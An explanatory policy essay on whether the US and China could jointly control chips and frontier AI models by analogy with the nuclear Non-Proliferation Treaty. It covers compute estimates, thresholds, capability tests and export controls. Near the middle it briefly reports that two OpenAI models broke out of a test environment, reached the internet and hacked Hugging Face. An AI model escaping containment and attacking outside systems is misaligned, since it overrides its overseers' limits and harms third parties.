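# US-Chinese Cooperation on Compute and the Spread of Frontier AI: How Far the Nuclear Nonproliferation Analogy Holds

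## Compute, frontier models and the nuclear treaty system

The United States and China hold most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hardware and most of its strongest AI models. Some analysts propose that the two governments use this position together to keep dangerous AI from other states and from criminal or terrorist groups. Their precedent is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other but still cooperated to stop more countries from building nuclear weapons. They compare the specialised chips that AI requires to the uranium and plutonium that bombs require.

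### Training and running a model

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly units in a network act on one another. To train a model, a developer feeds the network text split into tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and has it predict the next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. Further training, for instance on worked problems or people's ratings of answers, turns the raw network into a usable assistant. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the weights. The model takes in a question and computes an answer one token at a time.

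Both activities use compute, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. Compute is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that any model has reached at a given date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

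Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and runs the model there for users, so it can watch for abuse and cut a user off. If the developer instead publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, anyone may download, alter and run them. Bengio and colleagues see large benefits in open-weight models for research and business, particularly for people with few resources. They also point out that a developer cannot recall such a model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that misuse is harder to trace. Even without a model's weights, a developer can reproduce some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

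Training takes so many chips because it requires so much arithmetic. For each token, every weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. Working out the correction takes about four more, so training takes about six FLOP per weight per token. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked this rule in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, using Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100 chips, designed by the American company Nvidia.

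Running a model takes only two FLOP per weight for each token, so a single answer takes little compute, but one copy of a large model rarely fits on one chip. At two bytes per weight, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B fill 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, about a tenth of that. An operator can store the weights at lower precision and use fewer chips, at some risk to quality. The larger demand for compute comes from the number of users. OpenAI, which serves around a billion people, split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and training on one side and inference on the other, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI.

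The difference between training and inference costs matters for nonproliferation. Training is a single large expense that comes before anyone can use the model, while the cost of inference grows with use. A group that obtains finished weights avoids the cost of training and needs only enough chips to run the model for its own purposes.

### How many chips a training run needs

The number of chips follows from a short formula:

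total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act, lets developers use this formula instead of counting weights and tokens, and allows a 30% error in the result. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a run achieves in practice. It stays far below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20–60%.

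Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Its chips have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to the H100's 989 trillion, and run at 40% utilisation. Each chip then performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 over the 90 days, so the developer needs about 320,000 chips.

Such a run would be about twice the size of the largest one publicly known, for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The chips would make up a little under 2% of the world's AI computing capacity, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) measured at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, which lets analysts add up chips of different makes.) OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. So the leading companies have enough chips for a run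 of this size, but few others do.

The number of chips needed depends on utilisation and the length of the training run. At 20% utilisation the developer would need some 640,000 chips, and at 60% about 214,000. A nine-month run would need only about 107,000. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than roughly nine months stop making economic sense. The usual explanation is that a competitor who starts later, with better chips and methods, would overtake them. A group with 1,000 such chips would need 79 years. Developers have lengthened their runs, but they have added chips faster. In Epoch AI's analysis of the largest models since 2018, the number of chips per run grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year, training time by 1.5 and the speed of each chip by 1.4.

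The formula covers only the final training run. Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments beforehand, which took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A newcomer without a tested recipe would therefore need more compute than the formula suggests, though copying published methods would reduce the amount. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

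Regulators still use training compute because a developer can estimate it before a model exists. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of the run in the example, or about what 3,200 of the same chips could do in 90 days. A developer whose model exceeds it must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the most serious risks. Under the Commission's counting method, a developer that distils a model need not count the compute used to train the original, an exclusion that bears directly on the spread of AI.

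Whether governments could keep chips from anyone depends on who makes them and how the trade works. A few companies dominate the trade, which is the main reason analysts first looked to nuclear controls.

### The nuclear treaty system

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms split and release neutrons that split more atoms in a chain reaction. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the fissile form, uranium-235. Enrichment plants, which today mostly use fast-spinning centrifuges, raise that share to 3–5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel. Both kinds of plant have civilian uses, which makes them difficult for any system to control. A country that enriches uranium for its power stations already has most of what it needs to enrich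 uranium for bombs.

Knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb spread early, and control came to focus on fissile material. Carl Robichaud, in the magazine *Asterisk*, describes highly enriched uranium and plutonium as the limiting factor for nuclear weapons and suggests that compute is most likely the limiting factor for AI.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Governments approved its statute in 1956 and founded the agency in 1957, while the United States was sharing civilian nuclear technology abroad under its Atoms for Peace programme. The IAEA's job has always been both to help countries use nuclear technology and to check that they do not use it to make weapons. These checks, called safeguards, consist of accounting for nuclear material, monitoring it and inspecting the places that hold it.

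The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) of 1968 entered into force on 5 March 1970 and has two classes of member. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that test: the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has since built nuclear weapons. China, now a possible joint guardian of an AI regime, at first refused to join the NPT and acceded only in 1992.

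The members exchange three undertakings.

- **No spread.** Nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire them (Article I). Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to acquire them (Article II) and accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities (Article III). The treaty places no such duty to accept inspection on the five.
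- **Peaceful use.** All members keep an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those able to do so undertake to help others develop it (Article IV).
- **Eventual disarmament.** All members, the five included, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament (Article VI). They set no deadline.

Governments first agreed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for 25 years and extended it indefinitely in 1995. A member may still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, four of them outside the treaty. Historians still argue over how much of the restraint elsewhere is due to the treaty.

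Under Article III, members may not export fissile material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. The article does not specify which equipment counts, so in 1974 a group of exporting countries, the Zangger Committee, issued a "trigger list" of items whose sale requires safeguards. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines for sensitive sales. Its members apply the guidelines through national export controls, which are legal limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad. These supplier controls may be the more instructive half of the system for AI, because they need the agreement of only a few sellers, not every possible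 buyer.

### Nonproliferation and three other aims

"Nuclear-style" control of AI can mean several things. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, on problems ranging from deterrence between great powers to the safety rules for a single company. Even one proposal can have several aims. A strategy by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which Hatz discusses, combines deterrence between rivals, American competitiveness, and keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors.

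Nonproliferation means preventing a dangerous capability from reaching actors who do not yet have it. The proposed joint US-Chinese regime would aim to prevent all other countries, and private groups anywhere, from acquiring such a capability. As under the NPT, those who already have the capability would keep it.

In arms control, by contrast, rivals accept limits on capabilities they already have or are building, as Washington and Moscow did when the START treaties capped their long-range nuclear weapons. Success at one does not bring success at the other. Robichaud notes that few new countries acquired the bomb, yet the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended. But the two are hard to separate politically. Non-nuclear-weapon states got Article VI in return for their restraint, and third countries could reasonably ask what limits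 Washington and Beijing would accept on their own AI.

Governments also use export controls to deny technology to a rival. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies ran a joint committee, CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, and since 2022 Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. This aim is hard to reconcile with a joint US-Chinese regime. The same licensing requirement can keep a chip from a terrorist group or from China, and a joint regime would require China, whose purchases American rules now restrict, to control access to chips alongside the United States.

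Other proposals would slow AI development for everyone. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide halt to training runs above a compute threshold. A nonproliferation agreement, by contrast, would leave American and Chinese companies free to train ever larger models, so it would do little to address the fear that people will lose control of the most advanced systems, whoever builds them. Both approaches would use many of the same tools, though. To detect a large training run in a third country, the two governments would need the chip registries and checks on buyers that Al Ramiah and colleagues want for a pause.

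## The case for a joint US-Chinese regime

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued through much of 2026 that Washington and Beijing should agree to keep dangerous AI from everyone else. In January 2023 he had defended American controls on chip sales to China in the *Washington Post*, because he expected them to keep China from building frontier models. In March 2026 he spent eight days in China promoting a book about the AI company DeepMind. Chinese models were by then only months behind American ones, and the researchers and executives he met brought up AI safety before he did. His translator warned him that only an elite was having this conversation, and that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating. Mallaby repeated the warning when he made his case to *The Wire China* in May. He thinks the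 United States would be foolish not to try for a deal, though he does not claim that one is likely.

### Rival governments and rogue users

Mallaby distinguishes the danger of a war between the United States and China in which both use AI from the danger that criminals, terrorists or rogue states get hold of powerful models. He argues that deterrence dealt with the superpower rivalry in the Cold War, while the IAEA and the NPT dealt with the spread of the bomb to others, and that AI needs a similar division of labour.

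He is fairly relaxed about the rivalry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a podcast episode recorded in June 2026, he pointed out that the only country ever to drop atomic bombs did so when no other country had them, so a somewhat stronger China might make the world more stable. He is also open to negotiated limits between the two powers, like those on warheads. This is the least developed part of his case. Nuclear deterrence depended on each side knowing who had attacked it, but the source of a cyberattack is often hard to establish.

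Deterrence works even less well against a criminal gang, which has no territory to lose and no known location to retaliate against. For that reason, Mallaby wants a separate regime for the spread of AI and thinks Washington chose the wrong priority in 2022. He made this argument to Chris McGuire, who had worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, in a spring 2026 episode from the Council on Foreign Relations, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. Mallaby said that a government cannot treat China as the enemy, deny it chips, and still expect its help in keeping AI from terrorists. McGuire replied that joint management with China would be far riskier than a large American lead.

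### What the two governments would do

Each government would require developers to submit frontier models for testing before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. Testers would check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, or attack the controls of a dam, and developers could not release a model that gave such help. Mallaby argues that governments can regulate software in this way because developers train frontier models on huge clusters of chips that a government can find.

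Dangerous models would also have to stay closed. Without this rule the review would achieve little, since a model could pass with its safeguards on and users could remove them a day after its weights appeared online. Closed weights also preserve the developer's power to cut users off, which Mallaby calls a kill switch. He recognizes that the rule has a drawback. By September, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nvidia's Hugging Face Deal Highlights the Dangers of Open-Weight Models*, he and his co-host were discussing whether unsafe AI or an AI oligopoly was the greater worry.

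Both governments have to adopt these rules for either to benefit. If American companies held back their models while Chinese companies published the weights of similar ones, the United States would slow itself down without making anyone safer. In a July episode from the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, Mallaby said that AI development should be slow and safe everywhere or nowhere. He conceded that racing ahead and using the best models to repair a country's own defences is also a coherent policy, though not the one he would choose.

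Other countries would then have to follow, he told The Wire China, because "there's no other country in the world that has an independent tech stack", meaning its own chips, data centres and models. The United States and China would supply AI to any country that agreed not to release dangerous models openly, much as the NPT offers civilian nuclear technology to countries that forgo nuclear weapons. A country with a competent safety institute might also get its own kill switch.

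That account overstates how self-sufficient the two powers are. As Mallaby says elsewhere, the United States depends on Dutch machines for printing circuits and on factories in Taiwan. The regime would therefore need help from some third countries, as suppliers, from the start. Mallaby expects them to go along because the Dutch company ASML gave way to American pressure over sales to China, but such pressure has so far served American policy, not a joint one.

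China's reward could be looser chip controls. Mallaby would trade some of the controls for an agreement, but would not give them up in advance. He also thinks China has its own reasons to sign, because its government likes to regulate the internet and would not want a powerful hacking tool spreading at home.

### The eight premises

The case for a joint regime, in Mallaby's version or anyone else's, rests on eight premises:

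1. Without a regime, dangerous AI capability will reach people who can use it free of safeguards.
2. Governments can draw a workable line between what an agreement forbids and what it allows.
3. Suppliers can withhold advanced chips from those outside the agreement.
4. Withholding chips limits who has capable models.
5. The United States and China would both gain, and can reach agreement while they compete.
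6. Each can check that the other is complying.
7. The two can bring third countries in.
8. An imperfect agreement would be better than none.

If premise 1 is false, a regime would serve no purpose. If premise 5 is false, the United States and its allies could still build a regime without China, but it would not cover Chinese open-weight models. The other practical premises can hold in part. Chip controls may leak, inspectors may miss violations, and some countries may stay out. Premise 8 concerns how much of this an agreement can tolerate and still be worth having.

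Mallaby's argument depends on some of the premises more than others. Chips matter to him because large clusters are visible and third countries depend on foreign suppliers, but he mainly wants to control the release of finished models. He would even let China have more chips to achieve that. Premises 3 and 4 matter far more to proposals that ration chips directly.

### Will dangerous capability spread without a regime?

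Mallaby's evidence for premise 1 starts with Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, which said it could outdo people at some kinds of hacking. In April 2026 the Trump administration, which had until then opposed slowing American AI, stepped in to restrict who could use it. Mallaby fears an open-weight equivalent, which any criminal organisation could download.

How soon that might happen depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Mallaby put China six months behind the United States in May and eight months behind in June. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a more relevant estimate, from the British government's AI Security Institute, which looked specifically at cyber capabilities. In July, the institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that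 lag applied to Mythos, open-weight models would have matched its April abilities between August and November 2026. A lag measured on tests may not carry over exactly to real attacks, but Mallaby's argument would hold even if the lag were much longer, since he says the weights would still come out soon at 15 months.

Besides removing such a model's safeguards, attackers could improve it and turn it towards cyber or biological harm. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) reports that researchers have found people of varying expertise can do this with open models quickly and with limited compute.

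Mallaby illustrates the difference that closed weights make with a large cyberattack in Mexico, in which the attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. He says that both companies cut the attackers off, and in June he said that this ended the attack. In the spring he said that Anthropic had discovered for itself that the attackers were using Claude, but in June he said that someone had notified the companies. The discrepancy matters because a kill switch depends on monitoring to detect misuse, and a developer that learns of an attack from outsiders may learn of it late.

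The Mexican case supports a narrower conclusion than Mallaby draws. The attackers misused closed models, so keeping weights closed did not prevent the attack, but it gave the companies a way to interrupt it. That advantage lasts only while attackers have no comparable open-weight model to switch to. With one running on their own machines, the attackers could have carried on.

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese scholars, warns that AI could guide people with little training through obtaining materials, making a pathogen and even dispersing it. He gives no case in which this has happened. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, answers that such tools become most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight, easy access to materials across borders and the spread of practical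 know-how online. If he is right, governments can also reduce the danger at those other points. Michael O'Hanlon, in the same collection, suggests screening people who want to use advanced equipment for making DNA.

Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter *ChinaTalk*, has a different objection. He accepts that the capability will spread but doubts that harm must follow. A country with the best models can find and fix the flaws in its software before weaker models reach attackers, who will then face much harder targets. He also expects that serious hacking will come to require data centres with millions of dollars' worth of chips, which would leave it mostly to governments. He told Mallaby in July that security specialists foresee two or three awkward years and then much safer code.

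Mallaby replied that American companies do business everywhere, so someone would have to repair the systems of French and Korean banks as well. He added that defenders have to stop every attack, while an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds, and that no software update protects people in a shopping centre from a new biological virus. The argument about biology is his strongest because it does not depend on whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage in software, but it is also the one for which he has the least evidence. On cyberattacks, Schneider already accepts much of premise 1, since he forecasts a dangerous period of two or three years. The two men disagree mainly about whether a treaty could arrive in time to help.

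That same month, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to work out what had happened. Controls on the spread of AI would not have prevented the attack, because it came from inside a leading American laboratory, and wide access to a capable model helped the victim.

China might also restrict its models without any agreement. The head of one Chinese AI company told Mallaby that he was unsure how much longer it could keep publishing weights. Hsu writes in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* that Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed limits on overseas access to some models with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. Mallaby had worried that Beijing would restrict a dangerous model at home but let its companies export the weights. Limits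 on foreign access would ease that worry, but Beijing could lift them at any time, and once any capable developer releases a model's weights, they can't be recalled. On present evidence, premise 1 is sound for hacking tools and plausible but unproven for biological weapons.

### Four other designs

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), whose title plays on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, proposes a regime that begins with the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI widely, above all with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also keep outsiders from undercutting these rules, chiefly by controlling exports of AI chips and limiting the rental of computing power through the cloud. This bargain resembles Mallaby's offer to third countries, but it relies on the allies' hold on the chip trade and does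 not require Chinese consent.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Haydn Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that works more like the NPT's export rules. An international AI agency would set safeguards and check whether countries met them. Only countries that did could import state-of-the-art chips in large quantities. The members would build up to this gradually, beginning with a registry of chips and moving on to audits of suppliers and security features in the chips themselves. Belfield argues that exclusion would hurt a country because chips go out of date too fast for it to rely on a stockpile. He thinks China would probably remain outside the agency, given its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the existing controls and American fears of espionage. His scheme would at least give China a way to buy chips, which a flat ban does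 not. But while China stayed out, the agreement would not stop a Chinese company from publishing model weights.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is closest to Mallaby in its reasoning. In its account, the threat of sabotage by rivals deters states from trying to dominate through AI, while the spread of AI to terrorists is a separate problem. To address that problem, governments would track advanced chips and block smuggling, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards on the models that people can use. The plan relies on self-interest, because even governments that distrust one another do not want terrorists to have weapons of mass destruction. It is easier to begin than a treaty because each state can secure its own chips and weights without waiting for the others, but it gives third countries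 little in exchange for their restraint.

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, drafted a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead it, as in Mallaby's plan, but would accept the same limits as everyone else. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a fortieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer. Inspectors would track chips and check how their owners used them. Members would keep today's safe uses of AI and gain the assurance that no rival was racing ahead. They would give up the freedom to build stronger models, which Mallaby would leave to both powers so long as the results passed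 review. The draft's main limit is a number, whereas Mallaby's reviewers would have to judge how much help with hacking or biology is too much.

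## What an agreement would forbid

Premise 2 is that governments can draw a workable line between what an agreement forbids and what it allows. This line is easier to draw for nuclear technology than for AI, although the nuclear line is less clear than many comparisons suggest.

### Reactors and bombs

A nuclear weapon is a distinct object, and a non-nuclear-weapon state that builds one breaks the NPT, whatever its intentions. A power reactor cannot explode as a bomb does, because its fuel contains too little uranium-235. Getting from one to the other takes a few steps that inspectors can watch, mainly high enrichment and the separation of plutonium from spent fuel. In *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024), Klyman and Piliero call these hard lines between peaceful and military use. They note that the United States pursues nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50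 countries, in which the partners receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium.

In practice the lines are less clear. France separates plutonium to make reactor fuel, and civilian enrichment overlaps heavily with military enrichment. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. A plant has to remove some 825 of the other atoms to reach 4%, but only about 167 more to get from there to 90%. By the industry's usual measure of effort, a country that has reached 4% has done about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%.

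The NPT sets no maximum level of enrichment, either. While a member of the treaty, Iran enriched uranium to 60%, far above what power stations need, and said its programme was peaceful. Governments argued for years over what the enrichment meant, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants. Still, inspectors can weigh a stock of uranium and measure its enrichment, and the results mean the same thing in any country or decade.

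### Objections to any line for AI

AI has no gap between peaceful and harmful uses like the one between reactor fuel and a bomb. Klyman and Piliero point out that a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, with no separate "mode" for harm. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, raised a similar doubt with Mallaby, who recounted it to The Wire China. Goldsmith thinks unacceptable uses would be hard to define in a treaty, because good and bad uses of AI are much harder to tell apart than a reactor and a weapon.

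Mallaby's plan partly avoids this problem because it would restrict models and leave their uses to ordinary criminal law, which already prohibits breaking into someone's computer, with or without AI. But his reviewers would still face Goldsmith's difficulty, because an explanation of how a virus infects cells is useful both to a vaccine laboratory and to someone planning an attack.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, also object that AI is a general-purpose technology. They argue that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry, so restrictions on AI do far more economic harm. They concede that AI may make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, but point out that having more people with physics doctorates does too, and nobody regulates degrees as weapons.

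They also object that the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. Even a crude first bomb changes a state's position at once, whereas a better AI model is only more useful than a worse one, as with engines or aircraft carriers. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might one day give its creator a lasting, all-or-nothing advantage. Short of that, there is no obvious level of ability at which an agreement should draw the line.

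This second objection is strongest against a regime that aims to preserve the lead of the strongest states. Mallaby is worried about criminals and terrorists, who do not need to match anyone. They need only a model good enough for a particular task, and whether it is good enough can depend on a single skill. For example, an attacker whose model can find a flaw in a bank's software still has hard work to do if the model cannot also exploit it, but very little if it can. Governments also routinely set limits on continuous scales, including speed and uranium enrichment.

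The lack of a natural threshold makes a limit harder to negotiate, since each government can push for the number that suits its own companies. The naval powers that signed the Washington treaty of 1922 could measure their warships by tonnage. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI has no comparable unit, because the number of weights in a model is a poor guide to what it can do.

Critics of the nuclear comparison would mostly regulate conduct or set standards. Klyman and Piliero cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking. Such pledges bind governments but not the gangs that Mallaby fears. Horowitz and Kahn recommend existing models of regulation, including the US Food and Drug Administration, which is also Mallaby's model for reviewing AI before release. Their disagreement with him is therefore narrower than their title suggests.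 It is more about whether anyone can stop a capable model from spreading than about whether governments should test it.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control can apply at any stage from research to use. Governments have so far tried to set limits on AI models at training, capability testing, and release.

### Training compute

Compute thresholds already exist in law, at very different levels. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times the EU's figure and a hundred times the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. According to the National Law Review, the EU postponed parts of its AI Act in July 2026 but kept the original timetable for the duties on the largest general-purpose models.

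Figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) show how the choice of compute threshold affects which models are covered. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is over the draft treaty's limit but under the EU's. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-5 an estimated 6.6 × 10^25. GPT-4, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 405B all exceed the EU's threshold but fall below California's.

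The same figures show that compute is only a rough guide to ability. OpenAI released GPT-5 nearly two and a half years after GPT-4. It used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4 and less than twice as much as Llama 3.1 405B, but it was far more capable than either.

One reason is that developers can improve a model in ways that add little to its training compute. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer can also let a model reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and keep the best one. Both methods use inference compute, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing threshold regime attaches duties to training compute and none to inference compute. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer could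 reach frontier ability while staying under a threshold, by fine-tuning a smaller model, using more inference compute, reusing parts of existing models or enlarging one.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold can work only if advanced models require large clusters that governments can monitor, and any model that a developer can train below the threshold is safe enough to ignore. Better algorithms make the second condition harder to meet every year. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

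A fixed threshold also goes out of date. As companies train larger models, the law comes to cover products that nobody considers dangerous. CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, made roughly this complaint in November 2025, when it called the EU's threshold outdated and wanted it raised, as Euronews (2025) reported. But smaller models are also acquiring abilities that once required huge ones, which is a reason to lower the threshold, even though that would bring more harmless models under the law.

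Compute still has the advantage over the alternatives that two governments that distrust each other can calculate it without agreeing on what the model might do. That makes it a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, though it is a poor way to choose which to ban. The AI Act uses a compute threshold to choose models for examination, and developers may still release models that exceed it.

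### Tested capability

The United States adopted a capability threshold in June 2026. President Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to require licences.

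A test of this kind measures danger much more directly than a FLOP count does. It can flag a small model that can break into power stations and pass a huge one that cannot. The threshold should also stay useful for longer, because the ability to take control of a dam is dangerous however little compute went into it. But the tests need to be updated constantly, and a given level of hacking skill becomes less dangerous as defenders fix their software.

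Much depends on whether the line refers to a fixed level of skill or to the current frontier. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes covered models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, and notes that this benchmark moves. A moving benchmark fails for nonproliferation because it can stop covering a dangerous capability by the time open-weight models have it. If leading open-weight models reach the hacking ability of the best closed ones in four to seven months, as the British institute estimated, the closed models will have improved again by then. An open-weight equivalent of Mythos might no longer count as frontier, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal as the original.

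A fixed level has its own problems, most clearly in biology. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models frequently showed more biological expertise than human experts. A ban on expert-level biology would therefore have covered the leading commercial models more than a year ago. An agreement would need to forbid something more specific, such as help with particular steps in making or spreading a pathogen.

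Testers can also miss abilities. A model that fails a test may pass after fine-tuning, with better tools, or with ten times as much inference compute, so a treaty would have to specify all of these conditions. If a developer intends to publish a model's weights, testers would need to try the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them.

The secrecy of the American tests is another obstacle. IAPS, an American think tank, observed that the June order did not specify how covered models would be determined. Four months later the public still did not know, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026). Some secrecy makes sense at home, because published tests would let developers train their models to pass and would show attackers what to look for, but it would hardly work in a treaty. Beijing will not accept limits that an American spy agency sets with tests no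 Chinese official has seen, and joint tests would require each side to reveal some of what it knows about breaking into computers.

A high score is a reason to control access to a model, but even with a perfect test, governments would still have to decide who gets access and on what terms. In the same order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities gain access to covered frontier models where appropriate, because the same skill can be used to find flaws for attack or defense.

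### Manner of release

The US Commerce Department made an abrupt decision of this kind on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic that the company needed an export licence before any foreign national, inside the United States or abroad, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department appears to have acted on reports of ways round the models' safeguards, which Anthropic called minor and common to other models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

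Two weeks later the department let a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, Tech Policy Press reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the reversal as part of a pattern of flip-flopping.

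The episode was messy, but it showed that a government can widen or narrow access to a closed model within days, which it can't do once a model's weights are published. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) accepts this limit, though it argues for moving past a simple choice between open and closed models.

American export law was not written to control access to hosted models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department has usually understood the release of a technology to mean handing over something like source code. Users of a hosted model receive answers but never see the weights. The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities from its answers through distillation. But engineers can also reverse-engineer source code from a finished program, and export rules do not treat showing the finished program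 to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

American rules have also been strictest on closed models, which pose less risk of proliferation than open ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 regulation that controlled exports of some closed weights but exempted weights that anyone could download. A developer could have escaped the rule by publishing its model, which Mallaby wants to forbid. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

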